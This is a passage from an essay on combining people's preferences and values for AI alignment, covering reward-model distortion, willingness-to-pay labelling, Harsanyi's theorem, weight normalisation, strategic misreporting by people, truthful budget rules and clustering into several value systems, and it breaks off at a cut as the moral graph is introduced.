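| A | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |

If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the reward model scores A and B by how often people prefer each one to C, so B scores slightly higher than A. This matters only if the model can't learn to give C, for example because it has to stay close to the behaviour of an original model that almost never gives C. Training is then mainly a choice between A and B. Reward-based training picks B, which provides about a fifth of A's average welfare. Nash learning picks A, because about 70% of people prefer it to B in a direct comparison.

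Gölz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. The top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than one below it. They are particularly concerned that the site compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

The example with A, B and C depends on people mostly judging a response that the original model hardly ever gives. A developer who collects comparisons between the model's own responses would avoid the most extreme version of this mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the responses people judge match those the model gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, studies the effect of the mismatch when training also limits how extreme rewards can be. Its subtitle is more favourable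 to reward-based training, calling it "a decent utilitarian aligner".

Actual losses can also be much smaller than the bounds. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured welfare with ratings they had held back. For the group that did worst, the average distortion was 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under a method that adapts to groups. They also prove that their method's distortion for a group approaches 1 when nearly everyone in it has the same favourite, provided the model is free to give that response. But choosing among a few coffees is a low-stakes decision, and simulated comparisons can't show whether real people's answers are noisy in the way the theory assumes.

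### Can comparisons identify the best model?

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that strength of preference matters even when a developer has only one person to satisfy. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has slightly better wording on two others. B wins two of the three comparisons, but most people would prefer A.

The theorem states that no algorithm can always select the most preferred model if its only input is which response is better on each prompt. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one of them. Two hypothetical developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so the algorithm must choose the same model for both, and one developer gets the model they prefer less.

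The theorem applies to consistent choices between responses to the same prompt. An ordinal question about which of the two improvements matters more would settle the case in the proof. The result is a strong argument against relying on comparisons within single prompts, but not against ordinal questions in general. It also concerns one developer's preferences, and Whitfill and Slocum say they aren't aggregating preferences across people.

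Whitfill and Slocum propose asking for willingness to pay, the most someone would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. Training then fits the gaps between the model's scores to these amounts. They prove that this always selects the preferred model if the data cover every prompt and pair of responses, people report accurately, and each extra dollar is worth the same to them.

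Five paid labellers gave over 25,000 such judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. Stating an amount took them about 6–10% longer than making a plain comparison. Whitfill and Slocum used the data to modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and compared the modified version with the original in three experiments.

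In the first experiment, which gave the clearest result, labellers judged responses to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. The version that used amounts selected a preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for standard DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the version that used amounts selected a preferred model 92% of the time, and standard DPO 33%. This suggests the amounts contain useful information about trade-offs between prompts, although each "model" consisted of only three responses.

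In the second experiment, an existing reward model replaced human labellers. Training on the exact gaps between its scores produced an average reward 50% higher than training on its yes-or-no preferences, mostly because of pairs with large gaps. People can't report exact gaps, so the 50% figure is closer to an upper limit on the benefit than an estimate of it.

The third experiment trained a language model on the labellers' real judgements:

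| Measure | Standard DPO | With willingness to pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred the right response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

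The modified version did better where more was at stake and worse on style, which fits the theory. But both versions were close to guessing overall, and the "almost 55% more" wins that Whitfill and Slocum report on Arena-Hard amount to an increase of about two percentage points. The results also depended heavily on how strongly training kept the model close to its starting point. At the weakest setting, the modified version preferred the right response 65% of the time and standard DPO 50%, while at the strongest, both did so 34% of the time.

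### What would settle the disagreement

Gölz and colleagues' guarantees depend on people being less consistent when they care less. Whitfill and Slocum give a reason to doubt this. Nearly everyone would choose a response without a spelling mistake over the same response with one, and they would be just as consistent in choosing correct medical advice over dangerous advice, though that choice matters far more. Similarly, a citizen whose weights are 0.36 for safety and 0.34 for freedom may choose safety every time. If all the majority citizens do this, safety wins 60–40 again and the information about strength is lost.

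Whitfill and Slocum's data don't settle whether comparisons are a good guide to strength of preference. Whitfill and Slocum report that the amounts are more tightly clustered than the Bradley-Terry model implies, but the model describes the noise in individual choices and doesn't require the true gaps between different pairs of responses to follow any particular pattern. They also found that training on amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than training on comparisons. But we would expect a method trained to predict amounts to do better at this even if comparisons were a good guide.

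The labellers' stated amounts also contain errors. The labellers did not actually pay them, and on a small shared set of examples they agreed with each other only about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum also rescale each labeller's amounts to have the same spread, which removes any real difference in how much the labellers care overall. With so few labellers, it is hard to know how well the method would work for a whole population.

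A better test would ask the same people to compare each pair several times, some days apart, and to state the strength of their preference separately. It should include trivial differences that are easy to see, such as spelling mistakes, as well as important ones. If people's consistency predicted the strengths they reported for both kinds of difference, developers could rely on large numbers of comparisons; otherwise, they would need to ask about strength directly. The test should also give comparisons and numerical ratings the same amount of labelling time, since ratings take longer.

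Finding out whether extreme losses are rare requires data on how much people care. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. In the four datasets studied by Wojtowicz and colleagues, following a randomly chosen person led to losses far below the theoretical worst case. But they estimated the strength of people's preferences from their choices, so their figures would miss strong preferences that those choices don't reveal.

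Developers also have options between plain comparisons and full numerical reports. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person are enough under fairly mild assumptions about how preferences depend on the features of responses, because they show which preferences occur together. Asking people to choose the best of three responses can give similar information. Response times may also help, since people tend to decide faster when they care more, and developers can record them without asking more questions.

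## Whether weights can be compared between people and trusted

The town's average weights put freedom first because a gap of 0.75 in its favor for two citizens outweighs a gap of 0.02 against it for three. That is a good reason to put freedom first only if a difference of 0.1 in weight means the same for everyone and nobody has exaggerated their weights.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up people's utilities. It concerns lotteries, such as a 50% chance that the town puts safety first and a 50% chance that it puts fairness first. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three premises:

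1. Each person's ranking of lotteries follows expected utility theory. This means we can give every outcome a number for that person, and the person ranks lotteries by the average number they deliver.
2. The ranking for society as a whole follows the same theory.
3. If everyone finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, so does society. If at least one of them finds A strictly better, so does society.

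Harsanyi proved that society's number for an outcome x must then be a weighted sum of the individual numbers, apart from a constant:

W(x) = k₁ · u₁(x) + k₂ · u₂(x) + … + kₙ · uₙ(x)

By the third premise, two lotteries that are equally good for every person are equally good for society, so society's number depends only on the individual numbers. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's number for the toss is halfway between their numbers for the two lotteries, and so is society's. The rule that turns individual numbers into society's number must therefore preserve halfway points, and only a weighted sum (plus a constant) always does.

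The premises require the influence weights k to be positive but don't fix their size. Multiplying one person's numbers by ten and dividing their k by ten changes neither that person's ranking of lotteries nor society's. In the town, safety beats freedom if each mild citizen has more than 25 times the influence of each strong one, and freedom wins if the ratio is lower. Both results satisfy Harsanyi's premises. Adding a premise that treats everyone alike would make the influence weights equal, but only after someone has chosen a scale for each person's numbers.

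The premises are open to doubt. If two patients need the same donor heart equally, the second premise implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the heart to one of them outright, although many people would find the toss fairer.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's numbers may not measure welfare at all. Suppose one of the mild citizens is indifferent between getting freedom for certain and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of safety and a one-third chance of fairness. If fairness is 0 and safety is 1, freedom's utility is 2/3. But the citizen could be indifferent either because freedom would give them two-thirds of the benefit of safety, or because it would give them only half and they dislike gambling.

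Harsanyi replied that anyone who adds up these numbers to choose policies, but refuses to call them welfare, is engaged in a "camouflage operation". Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that words like "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory supplied one, so there was no separate quantity that the numbers could fail to match. But Greaves accepts that the theorem supports only a weighted sum. The theorem also gives little support to averaging value weights from questionnaires, because people don't produce those weights by choosing between lotteries. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a related worry about AI systems, that combining people's reported preferences may not track their welfare.

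### What each kind of comparison allows

Sen also worked out which rules become possible depending on what can be compared between people. The table follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. The middle column lists the ways people's numbers can be changed without losing information, and the last column gives an example of a rule that meets Arrow's conditions.

| What we can compare between people | Harmless changes | Possible rule |
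| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Multiply and shift each person's numbers separately | None |
| Levels (who is better off) | Stretch everyone's scale in the same way | Help the worst-off person |
| Units (who gains more) | Multiply everyone's numbers by the same factor, shift each person's separately | Maximise the total |
| The zero point | Stretch each person's scale separately, keeping zero fixed | Minimise the number of people below zero |
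| Levels, units and zero | Multiply everyone's numbers by the same factor | Maximise a total that gives extra weight to the worse-off |

The three rules in the middle rows all reject the street cameras if the citizens' scores for them measure welfare and doing nothing scores 0. The worst-off citizen would be at -0.44, the total would be -0.63, and two people would be below zero. However, the rules need different facts to reach that answer. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call richer information of this kind the most promising way out of Arrow's theorem.

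Averaging people's weights requires only that their units be comparable. Adding 5 to all of one person's numbers raises every option's total by 5, so the ranking stays the same. But multiplying that person's numbers by 5 can change the winner. A designer who averages weights therefore has to defend the claim that a gain of 0.1 is equally large for everyone.

### Putting everyone on the same scale

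Requiring each person's weights to add up to one makes them comparable between people only by convention. Suppose one citizen rates the importance of safety, freedom and fairness at 10, 5 and 5, and another rates them at 2, 1 and 1. Dividing each rating by that citizen's total gives both citizens weights of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. These weights would be the same whether the second citizen cares much less about all three values or just uses low numbers.

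There are other conventions. Range normalisation sets each person's lowest number to 0 and highest to 1, so everyone has the same gap between best and worst. Variance normalisation subtracts each person's average and divides by their standard deviation, which gives everyone the same typical spread. To see the difference, change the town slightly. Three citizens now have weights of 0.36 for safety, 0.33 for freedom and 0.31 for fairness, and the other two have 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. The averages are:

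| Method | Safety | Freedom | Fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights add up to one | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Equal range | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Equal variance | 0.50 | 0.47 | -0.96 |

Freedom wins easily when weights add up to one, wins narrowly with equal ranges, and loses narrowly with equal variances. The last two methods magnify the mild citizens' preferences. Equalising ranges, for example, makes the mild citizens' range of 0.05 count as much as the other citizens' range of 0.70.

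One philosophical defence of range normalisation starts from the view that welfare consists in getting what you want. On that view, a person's best and worst options are natural endpoints, and perhaps everyone's best option is equally good for them and everyone's worst equally bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article notes the usual objection that this measure is misleading for people who have expensive tastes or have learned to expect little.

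The result also depends on the list of values. Suppose the town adds a fourth value that all five citizens give a weight of zero. The mild citizens' range grows from 0.05 to 0.36, so the normalised gap between safety and freedom shrinks from 0.60 to 0.08. With equal variances, the winner changes from safety to freedom, although nobody cares about the new value. Weights that add up to one don't change in this case, but the advantage is modest because they have their own problem when somebody splits a value in two.

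### Policy aggregation

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) try to avoid choosing a scale for each person's rewards. They study a system that acts over many steps and has a separate reward function for each person. Doubling one person's rewards doesn't change which policy is best for them, so nobody could detect the change by watching that person act. But it can change which policy has the highest total reward. They therefore ignore the size of the rewards and use the share of all possible policies that a person likes less than a given one. Because there are infinitely many policies, they treat them as points in a space and measure this share by volume.

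Suppose the original town divides a budget among safety, freedom and fairness, and a citizen's reward is the sum of the three shares, each multiplied by the citizen's weight for that value. Spending everything on freedom gives the highest total reward across citizens. That is the best possible split for the two strong citizens, and the three mild ones prefer it to two-thirds of all splits. The max-quantile rule instead picks the split that makes the lowest of these percentages as high as possible. It would spend about 35% on safety and 65% on freedom, which every citizen prefers to about 86% of splits. Multiplying any citizen's weights by ten would not change this split.

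Alamdari and colleagues prove that, however many people there are, some policy does at least as well as 37% (1/e) of policies for every person. No higher guarantee is possible for every number of people. If each person wants to avoid a different action, the best guarantee is 44% with three actions and falls towards 37% as the number of actions grows. The paper's own example, in which each person wants a different action, is meant to show this limit but doesn't work as written, because with three people and three actions, an equal split between the actions does at least as well as 56% of policies for all of them.

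The researchers tested the rules on a simulated system that could inspect only one of five warehouses at a time. Five people each cared about a different warehouse, and their penalties for incidents were on randomly chosen scales. On the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone does equally well, maximising the total of the raw rewards scored 0.44 and the max-quantile rule scored 0.02. The gap shows how much harm mismatched scales can do. It doesn't show that the max-quantile rule is better than range normalisation, because the researchers totalled raw rewards but judged the outcomes on a normalised scale.

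The method also makes its own comparison between people by treating the 86th percentile of one person's ranking as equivalent to the 86th percentile of another's. And it depends on how the designer describes the options, since listing the same action twice changes the volumes and so may change the chosen policy. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) similarly concludes that social choice in general doesn't strictly require comparisons of welfare, but that a broader version of that requirement still holds.

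### How two citizens can change the result

Even if the scales match, people may not report their real weights. Suppose two of the original town's three mild citizens report that they put all their weight on safety. The average weight on safety rises from 0.236 to 0.492, and the average weight on freedom falls from 0.524 to 0.388. The consensus score for street cameras rises from -0.126 to 0.161, so the town installs them, as these two citizens wanted.

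The best lie depends on what people want to achieve. If the two citizens want consensus weights close to their own, putting all their weight on safety barely helps, because it reduces their total distance from the consensus only from 0.368 to 0.360. Reporting 0.60 for safety, 0 for freedom and 0.40 for fairness would reduce it to 0.096. This lie is also harder to spot, and the town would still install the cameras.

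The other citizens can do the same. If all five put their full weight on their favourite value, the averages are 0.60 for safety, 0.40 for freedom and 0 for fairness. The town collected weights to learn how strongly people hold each value, but these averages only show the share of citizens who put each value first.

### Medians and phantom votes

The median resists exaggeration when the group is choosing a single number. If the two strong citizens report a weight of 1 on freedom instead of 0.80, the mean rises from 0.524 to 0.604, but the median stays at 0.34. Someone above the median can't raise it by reporting a higher number, and reporting a number below it can only push it down. This works as long as everyone prefers a result closer to their own number.

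In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin found a family of rules like this, which add fixed "phantom" votes to the real ones and take the median of all the votes. When there are two values to weigh, these are the only truthful rules that treat all people alike and respond smoothly to their reports. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) shows that one of them is also proportional, meaning that if 60% of people want everything spent on one option and 40% on the other, the result is a 60–40 split. This rule spaces the phantoms evenly from 0 to 1. If the town were weighing freedom against everything else, the phantoms would be at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and freedom would get 0.40.

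With three or more values, the median weights for each value may not add up to one. For example, they total only 0.9 for three people with weights of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). Rescaling the medians to add up to one gives each value a third, but it brings back the incentive to lie. If the first person reports (0.64, 0.26, 0.10), the rescaled medians are about 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, and the total distance between that person's true weights and the result falls from 0.53 to 0.50.

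Freeman and colleagues solve this with phantoms that move:

1. Add one more phantom than there are people to the votes on each value, and start all the phantoms at 0. Every median is then 0.
2. Raise the phantoms on a fixed schedule, which is the same for every value. The medians rise with them.
3. Stop when the medians add up to one.

In the independent markets version, the phantoms stay evenly spaced as they rise. For the three people above, the phantoms can stop at 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, which makes every median a third. If the first person tells the same lie, every median is still a third.

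The proof that lying never helps has two parts. If the phantoms stay fixed, a lie either moves a median away from the liar's real weight or leaves it unchanged. The phantoms then shift so that the medians add up to one again. This shift may help the liar, but never by more than the lie hurt them in the first part.

### What truthfulness costs

In the original town, the independent markets rule gives weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the same as the mild citizens' weights. The two strong citizens can't gain by lying, but the strength of their preference for freedom doesn't affect the result. As with separate medians, the town would install the cameras even though this would lower total welfare.

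Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, even outside the moving-phantom family. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) introduced truthful rules outside the family, which take a moving-phantom result, cap any share that is too large, and spread the excess evenly over the other values. But with m values, there are reports for which every truthful rule that is continuous and treats all people and all values alike ends up at a total distance of at least (m − 1)/m from the mean. For three values that is 0.67, and at least one value's weight is off by a third.

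Truthfulness and proportionality together also conflict with efficiency. A result is efficient if no other result would be closer to one person's weights without being further from someone else's. The only efficient moving-phantom rule minimises the total distance to everyone's weights, and it isn't proportional. If 100 people want the whole budget spent on one project and 99 want it spent on another, the first project gets everything. Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences*, prove that with more than two alternatives no rule can be truthful, efficient and proportional, whether people judge results by the total distance from their own weights or by the largest single gap.

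These guarantees also depend on how people judge the result. Brandt and colleagues consider people who judge it by whichever value gets the smallest fraction of the weight they wanted for it. Suppose two such people want (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2). Independent markets returns (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which gives the first person 75% of what they wanted on the first value. If that person instead reports (0.82, 0.18, 0), the result becomes (0.62, 0.18, 0.2), and they get at least 77.5% on both values they care about. For people like this, a different rule, which chooses the result that maximises the product of everyone's satisfaction, is truthful, efficient and fair.

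A designer would have to know which description fits. The citizens who lied to get street cameras fit neither, because they cared about a decision, not the weights. Brandt and colleagues also cite a theorem by Lin Zhou. If people may have any continuous and convex preferences over the possible results, a rule that gives no one a reason to lie must follow a single person's preferences, unless its results all lie along a line.

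### Rankings face the same test

Switching to rankings doesn't make people honest. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that no rule for choosing an option can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any rankings that people might have.
- It always picks exactly one winner.
- At least three options can win.
- No single person always gets their way.
- Nobody can ever get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

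The same two mild citizens can manipulate Borda's rule, for example. With honest rankings, freedom beats safety by 7 points to 6. If the two citizens keep their true first choice but move freedom from second place to last, freedom drops to 5 points and safety wins.

Gibbard's result also covers other kinds of ballot, so asking for weights doesn't avoid it. Truthful budget rules are possible because they assume that everyone wants the result to be close to their own weights. Medians rely on a similar assumption. A vote between two options is also truthful, and so is following a randomly chosen person, although the random rule loses some welfare.

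The theorem shows that opportunities to manipulate exist, not that people use them. To manipulate a vote, a person needs detailed information about other people's preferences, and for some rules the calculation is very hard when there are many options, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In an experiment, Harrison and McDaniel found that Kemeny's rule resisted manipulation in practice for this reason. With only three values, though, anyone who can guess the likely result could work out how to manipulate it.

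### Strategic feedback in AI training

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to people who compare a model's responses. They prove that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under two existing methods for learning from people who disagree. For one of them, a single strategic labeller can, in the worst case, make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, the labeller pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, which shifts the model's behaviour on the features that do matter.

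They use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that guaranteeing truthfulness can greatly reduce welfare here too. With k labellers, any fully truthful method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible total welfare, so with five labellers it could lose 80%. Their alternative is approximately truthful. It estimates each labeller's weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and picks the policy that does best under the most pessimistic plausible medians. Its results approach the best possible as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow.

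The guarantee holds only if the model can adjust every feature independently of the others. A town that can't increase safety without reducing freedom, for example, doesn't meet this condition. This is a serious restriction for a shared value system, because people need such a system mainly when values conflict.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, still average labellers' feedback but adjust each labeller's weight over time to give them an incentive to report honestly. In their model, the loss compared with following the most accurate labeller grows with the square root of the number of rounds, rather than in proportion to the number of rounds as it does with simple averaging. Their simulations support this result. The approach makes sense for questions with a correct answer, but it is unclear who the most accurate labeller would be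 when people disagree about freedom and safety.

None of this work documents real labellers misreporting on purpose. Paid labellers probably have little reason to, since one person's answers rarely change a product they care about. Residents voting on their own streets have more at stake. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) still lists resistance to strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems.

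There is better evidence that answers can be unreliable even when people aren't answering strategically. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that in two datasets of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms, people's inconsistencies tend in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points. So how a developer decides whose answers to trust can matter as much as the choice of aggregation rule. However, a consistency check wouldn't catch the two citizens who exaggerated about safety, because they could give the same false answer every time.

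## One consensus or several

Even when people report honest and comparable weights, the average may not match anyone's view. In the invented town, the mean weight on freedom is far from every citizen's. Liscio and colleagues warn that people may cluster around several consensuses, and that a single consensus might not represent any individual. The town is also an easy case because its citizens agree on every judgement, while real people often disagree about what the values mean.

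### When people mean different things by a value

Abia Alonso and colleagues give the example of security and guns. Many people think security requires gun control, while others think it requires being able to defend themselves with a gun. Suppose half of a population judges gun ownership at -0.8 under security and the other half at 0.8. The average is 0, which would mean that guns have nothing to do with security, a view nobody holds. The median is no better, because an even split leaves it undetermined and one extra person on either side would make that side's view the whole definition.

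Merging weights and judgements separately can also reverse a decision. Take two people who care about security and freedom, and a proposal to relax the gun laws:

| | Weight on security | Weight on freedom | Judgement under security | Judgement under freedom | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First person | 0.9 | 0.1 | -0.8 | 0.2 | -0.70 |
| Second person | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.26 |
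| Consensus from averages | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The two people's scores average -0.22, but the consensus approves the proposal. Averaging gives both readings of security equal influence, although only the first person cares much about security. The mean weights maximise total welfare only when everyone shares the same judgements.

Abia Alonso and colleagues discuss three ways to deal with this. One is for the designer to assume a shared meaning, which is reasonable for traffic, where "security" nearly always refers to the risk of an accident. But for guns, the designer would have to take a side unless people agreed on a definition first.

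The designer can also split security into personal and public security, as Abia Alonso's thesis recommends. Gun owners would then put personal security first, while supporters of gun control would put public security first. This turns a dispute about what security means into one about priorities, which weights and rankings can represent. It works only if the two sides meant different things by "security". Some gun owners also believe that armed citizens make the public safer, and splitting the value doesn't settle whether they are right.

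Finally, the designer can group people who understand the values in similar ways and find a consensus for each group. This preserves each interpretation but produces several value systems instead of one.

### Letting people sort themselves into groups

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues turned the idea of grouping into a full method. Each person supplies their weights and judgements, along with two tolerances, which state how far they would let a group's weights and judgements differ from their own. The method then works as follows:

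1. Link two people if the distance between their weights is below the smaller of their two tolerances, and the same is true of their judgements.
2. Move each person's position a little towards those of the people they are linked to, while also pulling it back towards their original position.
3. Check the links again. Drop any between people who are now too far apart, and add new ones between people who have come close enough.
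4. Repeat, with a weaker and weaker pull towards the original positions, until everyone in a connected group has the same position.

People share their positions only with those they are linked to, so no central computer has to hold everyone's data. The researchers consider this useful in sensitive areas such as medicine and defence.

In the town, the straight-line distance between the weights of the two kinds of citizen is about 0.57. If the two strong supporters of freedom accept a distance of at most 0.5, the town splits into a group of three and a group of two, however flexible the majority is. If everyone accepts a distance of up to 0.6, all five converge on one system.

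That system is not the average. The pull towards a person's original weights comes from a utility function, which subtracts the square of this amount for every value:

(c(v) − wᵢ(v)) / (1 − wᵢ(v))

The division makes a gap count for more on the values a person holds most strongly. A citizen with a weight of 0.80 on freedom divides by 0.20, and one with a weight of 0.34 divides by 0.66, so the same gap counts about eleven times as much for the first citizen. With all five citizens in one group, freedom gets a weight of about 0.72, while the mean is 0.52. People who put nearly all their weight on one value therefore have much more influence over that value's result, which gives everyone a reason to exaggerate.

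The method can also move people further than their tolerances allow, because it checks the distance between people's current positions, not the distance from where each person started. Suppose four people have the same weights and differ only on one judgement, which they put at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and each has a tolerance of 0.25. Each is close enough to the next to form a link, so all four converge on 0.5, which moves the two at the ends by 0.3. A final check that lets people leave the group would fix this.

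### The Dutch and European groups

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on 876 participants in the Dutch energy consultation and on countries in the European Values Study. They didn't ask anyone how far they would move. Instead, they gave everyone the same tolerances, taken from the distances between participants:

| Share of distances below the tolerance | Dutch groups | European groups |
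| --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter | 45 | 11 |
| Half | 8 | 2 |
| Three-quarters | 3 | 1 |
| All | 1 | Not tested |

The 45 Dutch groups consisted of one large group and many much smaller ones, often with a single member. The researchers prefer the eight-group version, in which each of the six policy options comes first, alone or tied, for at least one group. Making the municipality the Netherlands' sustainable energy provider is one group's top choice and another's last. Knowing this is useful to a council but doesn't determine which policy it should adopt.

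When the European countries form two groups, one is mainly Eastern European, with Italy and Portugal, and leans towards religiosity. The other is mostly Western European and leans towards permissiveness. Under permissiveness, one group judges adoption by same-sex couples at -0.38 and the other at 0.32. Lera-Leri and colleagues' single consensus for 34 countries was -0.054, a nearly neutral view that neither group holds. The paper says the religious group judges adoption and divorce more favourably, but the group labels are probably swapped, because Lera-Leri and colleagues' merged judgements of adoption became more favourable when large, permissive countries got more influence.

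The researchers report that people's utilities improved substantially compared with ℓp aggregation at p = 1 and p = ∞, but they measure this with the same utility function their method maximises. With one group, the method is designed to find the single system with the highest total utility, so neither alternative could have scored higher on that total. With more groups, members are automatically closer to their group's system, and giving each person their own group would produce perfect scores. A better test would compare the method with another way of forming the same number of groups, and ask participants whether they accept the result.

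### Learning several value systems from choices

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues infer the groups from choices, so nobody has to state weights or tolerances. They used a Swiss survey in which 388 train travellers each made nine choices between two routes. The values were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. The method learns one shared meaning for each value, then alternates between assigning each traveller to the value system that best predicts their choices and adjusting each system's weights to fit its travellers. Occasional random changes help keep it from getting stuck on a poor solution.

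The researchers want value systems that represent people well but aren't redundant. They measure representativeness as the average share of a traveller's choices that their group's system predicts, and conciseness as the share of choices on which the two most similar systems disagree. Adding groups tends to raise representativeness and lower conciseness.

A single value system represented 80.7% of choices, two represented 81.5%, and three represented 84.5%. The researchers' combined score favoured two, but they chose three because two barely improved on one. The three groups were:

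| Group's main priority | Travellers | Weights on time, cost and comfort | Choices represented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% |

Business travellers made up 23% of the time group but only 9% of the sample, and shoppers made up 16% of the cost group but 8% of the sample. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues take this as a sign that the groups are realistic. It also suggests the method may be sorting trips as much as people, since someone who pays for speed on a business trip may look for a cheap ticket on a shopping trip.

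Another result in the paper casts doubt on how much the travellers disagreed. When the researchers trained a single model to predict everyone's choices without tying it to the three values, it matched 96.4% of them. The model may have partly memorised the data. But if the figure is roughly right, most of the single value system's errors came from describing journeys as a weighted sum of three values, not from differences between travellers.

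A follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extends the method to sequences of decisions and learns a way of acting for each group. The tests used only simulated people. In one, 28 drivers had 14 different value systems, and the method described them with four to six groups while correctly predicting about 91% of comparisons it hadn't seen. A few groups can therefore represent many value systems, at least for simulated drivers whose preferences are exact weighted sums.

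Both papers assume people nearly agree on what the values mean. In the Swiss study, the researchers supplied the meanings, for example by treating the faster route as the more time-efficient one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that this assumption may fail in multicultural societies, so the method would be a poor fit for the dispute over guns.

### Negotiated norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to aggregation itself, whether it produces one consensus or several. For example, most users may say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but that doesn't make it fair to the authors. Letting copyright holders refuse could be the better rule.

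They also doubt the theoretical case for adding up preferences, which relies on Harsanyi's theorem, because people may find some options impossible to compare. They see a political obstacle too, since no developer has much incentive to build a system that serves all of humanity impartially, and a system powerful enough to do so would put immense power in a few hands.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead negotiate norms for each role that AI plays. Self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road, for example, and assistants should avoid harmful language. People with different priorities can accept the same norm for different reasons, which should be easier than agreeing on a scale that ranks every outcome. The researchers favour norms that developers can justify to everyone affected, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

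Negotiation can also produce new options, an advantage they don't emphasise. Suppose the town's two camps discuss the street cameras and come up with cameras that photograph only speeding cars, which everyone rates at 0.5 for safety and -0.02 for freedom. The majority citizens' scores are about 0.17 and the other two citizens' are about 0.01, so everyone gains. The town would also have approved these cameras using the mean weights, but only if somebody had listed them as an option.

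When people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that those people would hypothetically agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops this idea for AI systems with limited time and computing power, which would approximate what everyone would accept rather than work it out in full. However, the paper assumes that agreements aim at mutual benefit, which it defines by people's preferences or welfare, "perhaps aggregated in some nonstandard way". Predicting an agreement may therefore require the comparisons between people that negotiation was meant to avoid.

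Negotiators can also agree on something harmful. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that a fair procedure among people with bad values may endorse those values. Where bribery is normal, for instance, a model that follows local norms would come under pressure to help people arrange bribes. Kazeev and Phan propose a fixed minimum standard for all AI systems, which requires each system to be as competent as possible within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. People's differing values would count only once that standard is met.

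A floor like this would rule out some bad agreements, but somebody still has to define it. Kazeev and Phan defend theirs as what people want from AI when they reflect, which is also a claim about people's preferences. The floor also leaves most value conflicts unresolved. For example, the town could install the cameras or reject them without anyone lying or breaking the law.

### The moral graph

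Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that averaging throws away two kinds of information. Values depend on context, so advice that suits one situation may be wrong in another. And people learn, so they come to see some values as wiser than ones they used to hold. The researchers propose to record both in a "moral graph", which they build as follows:

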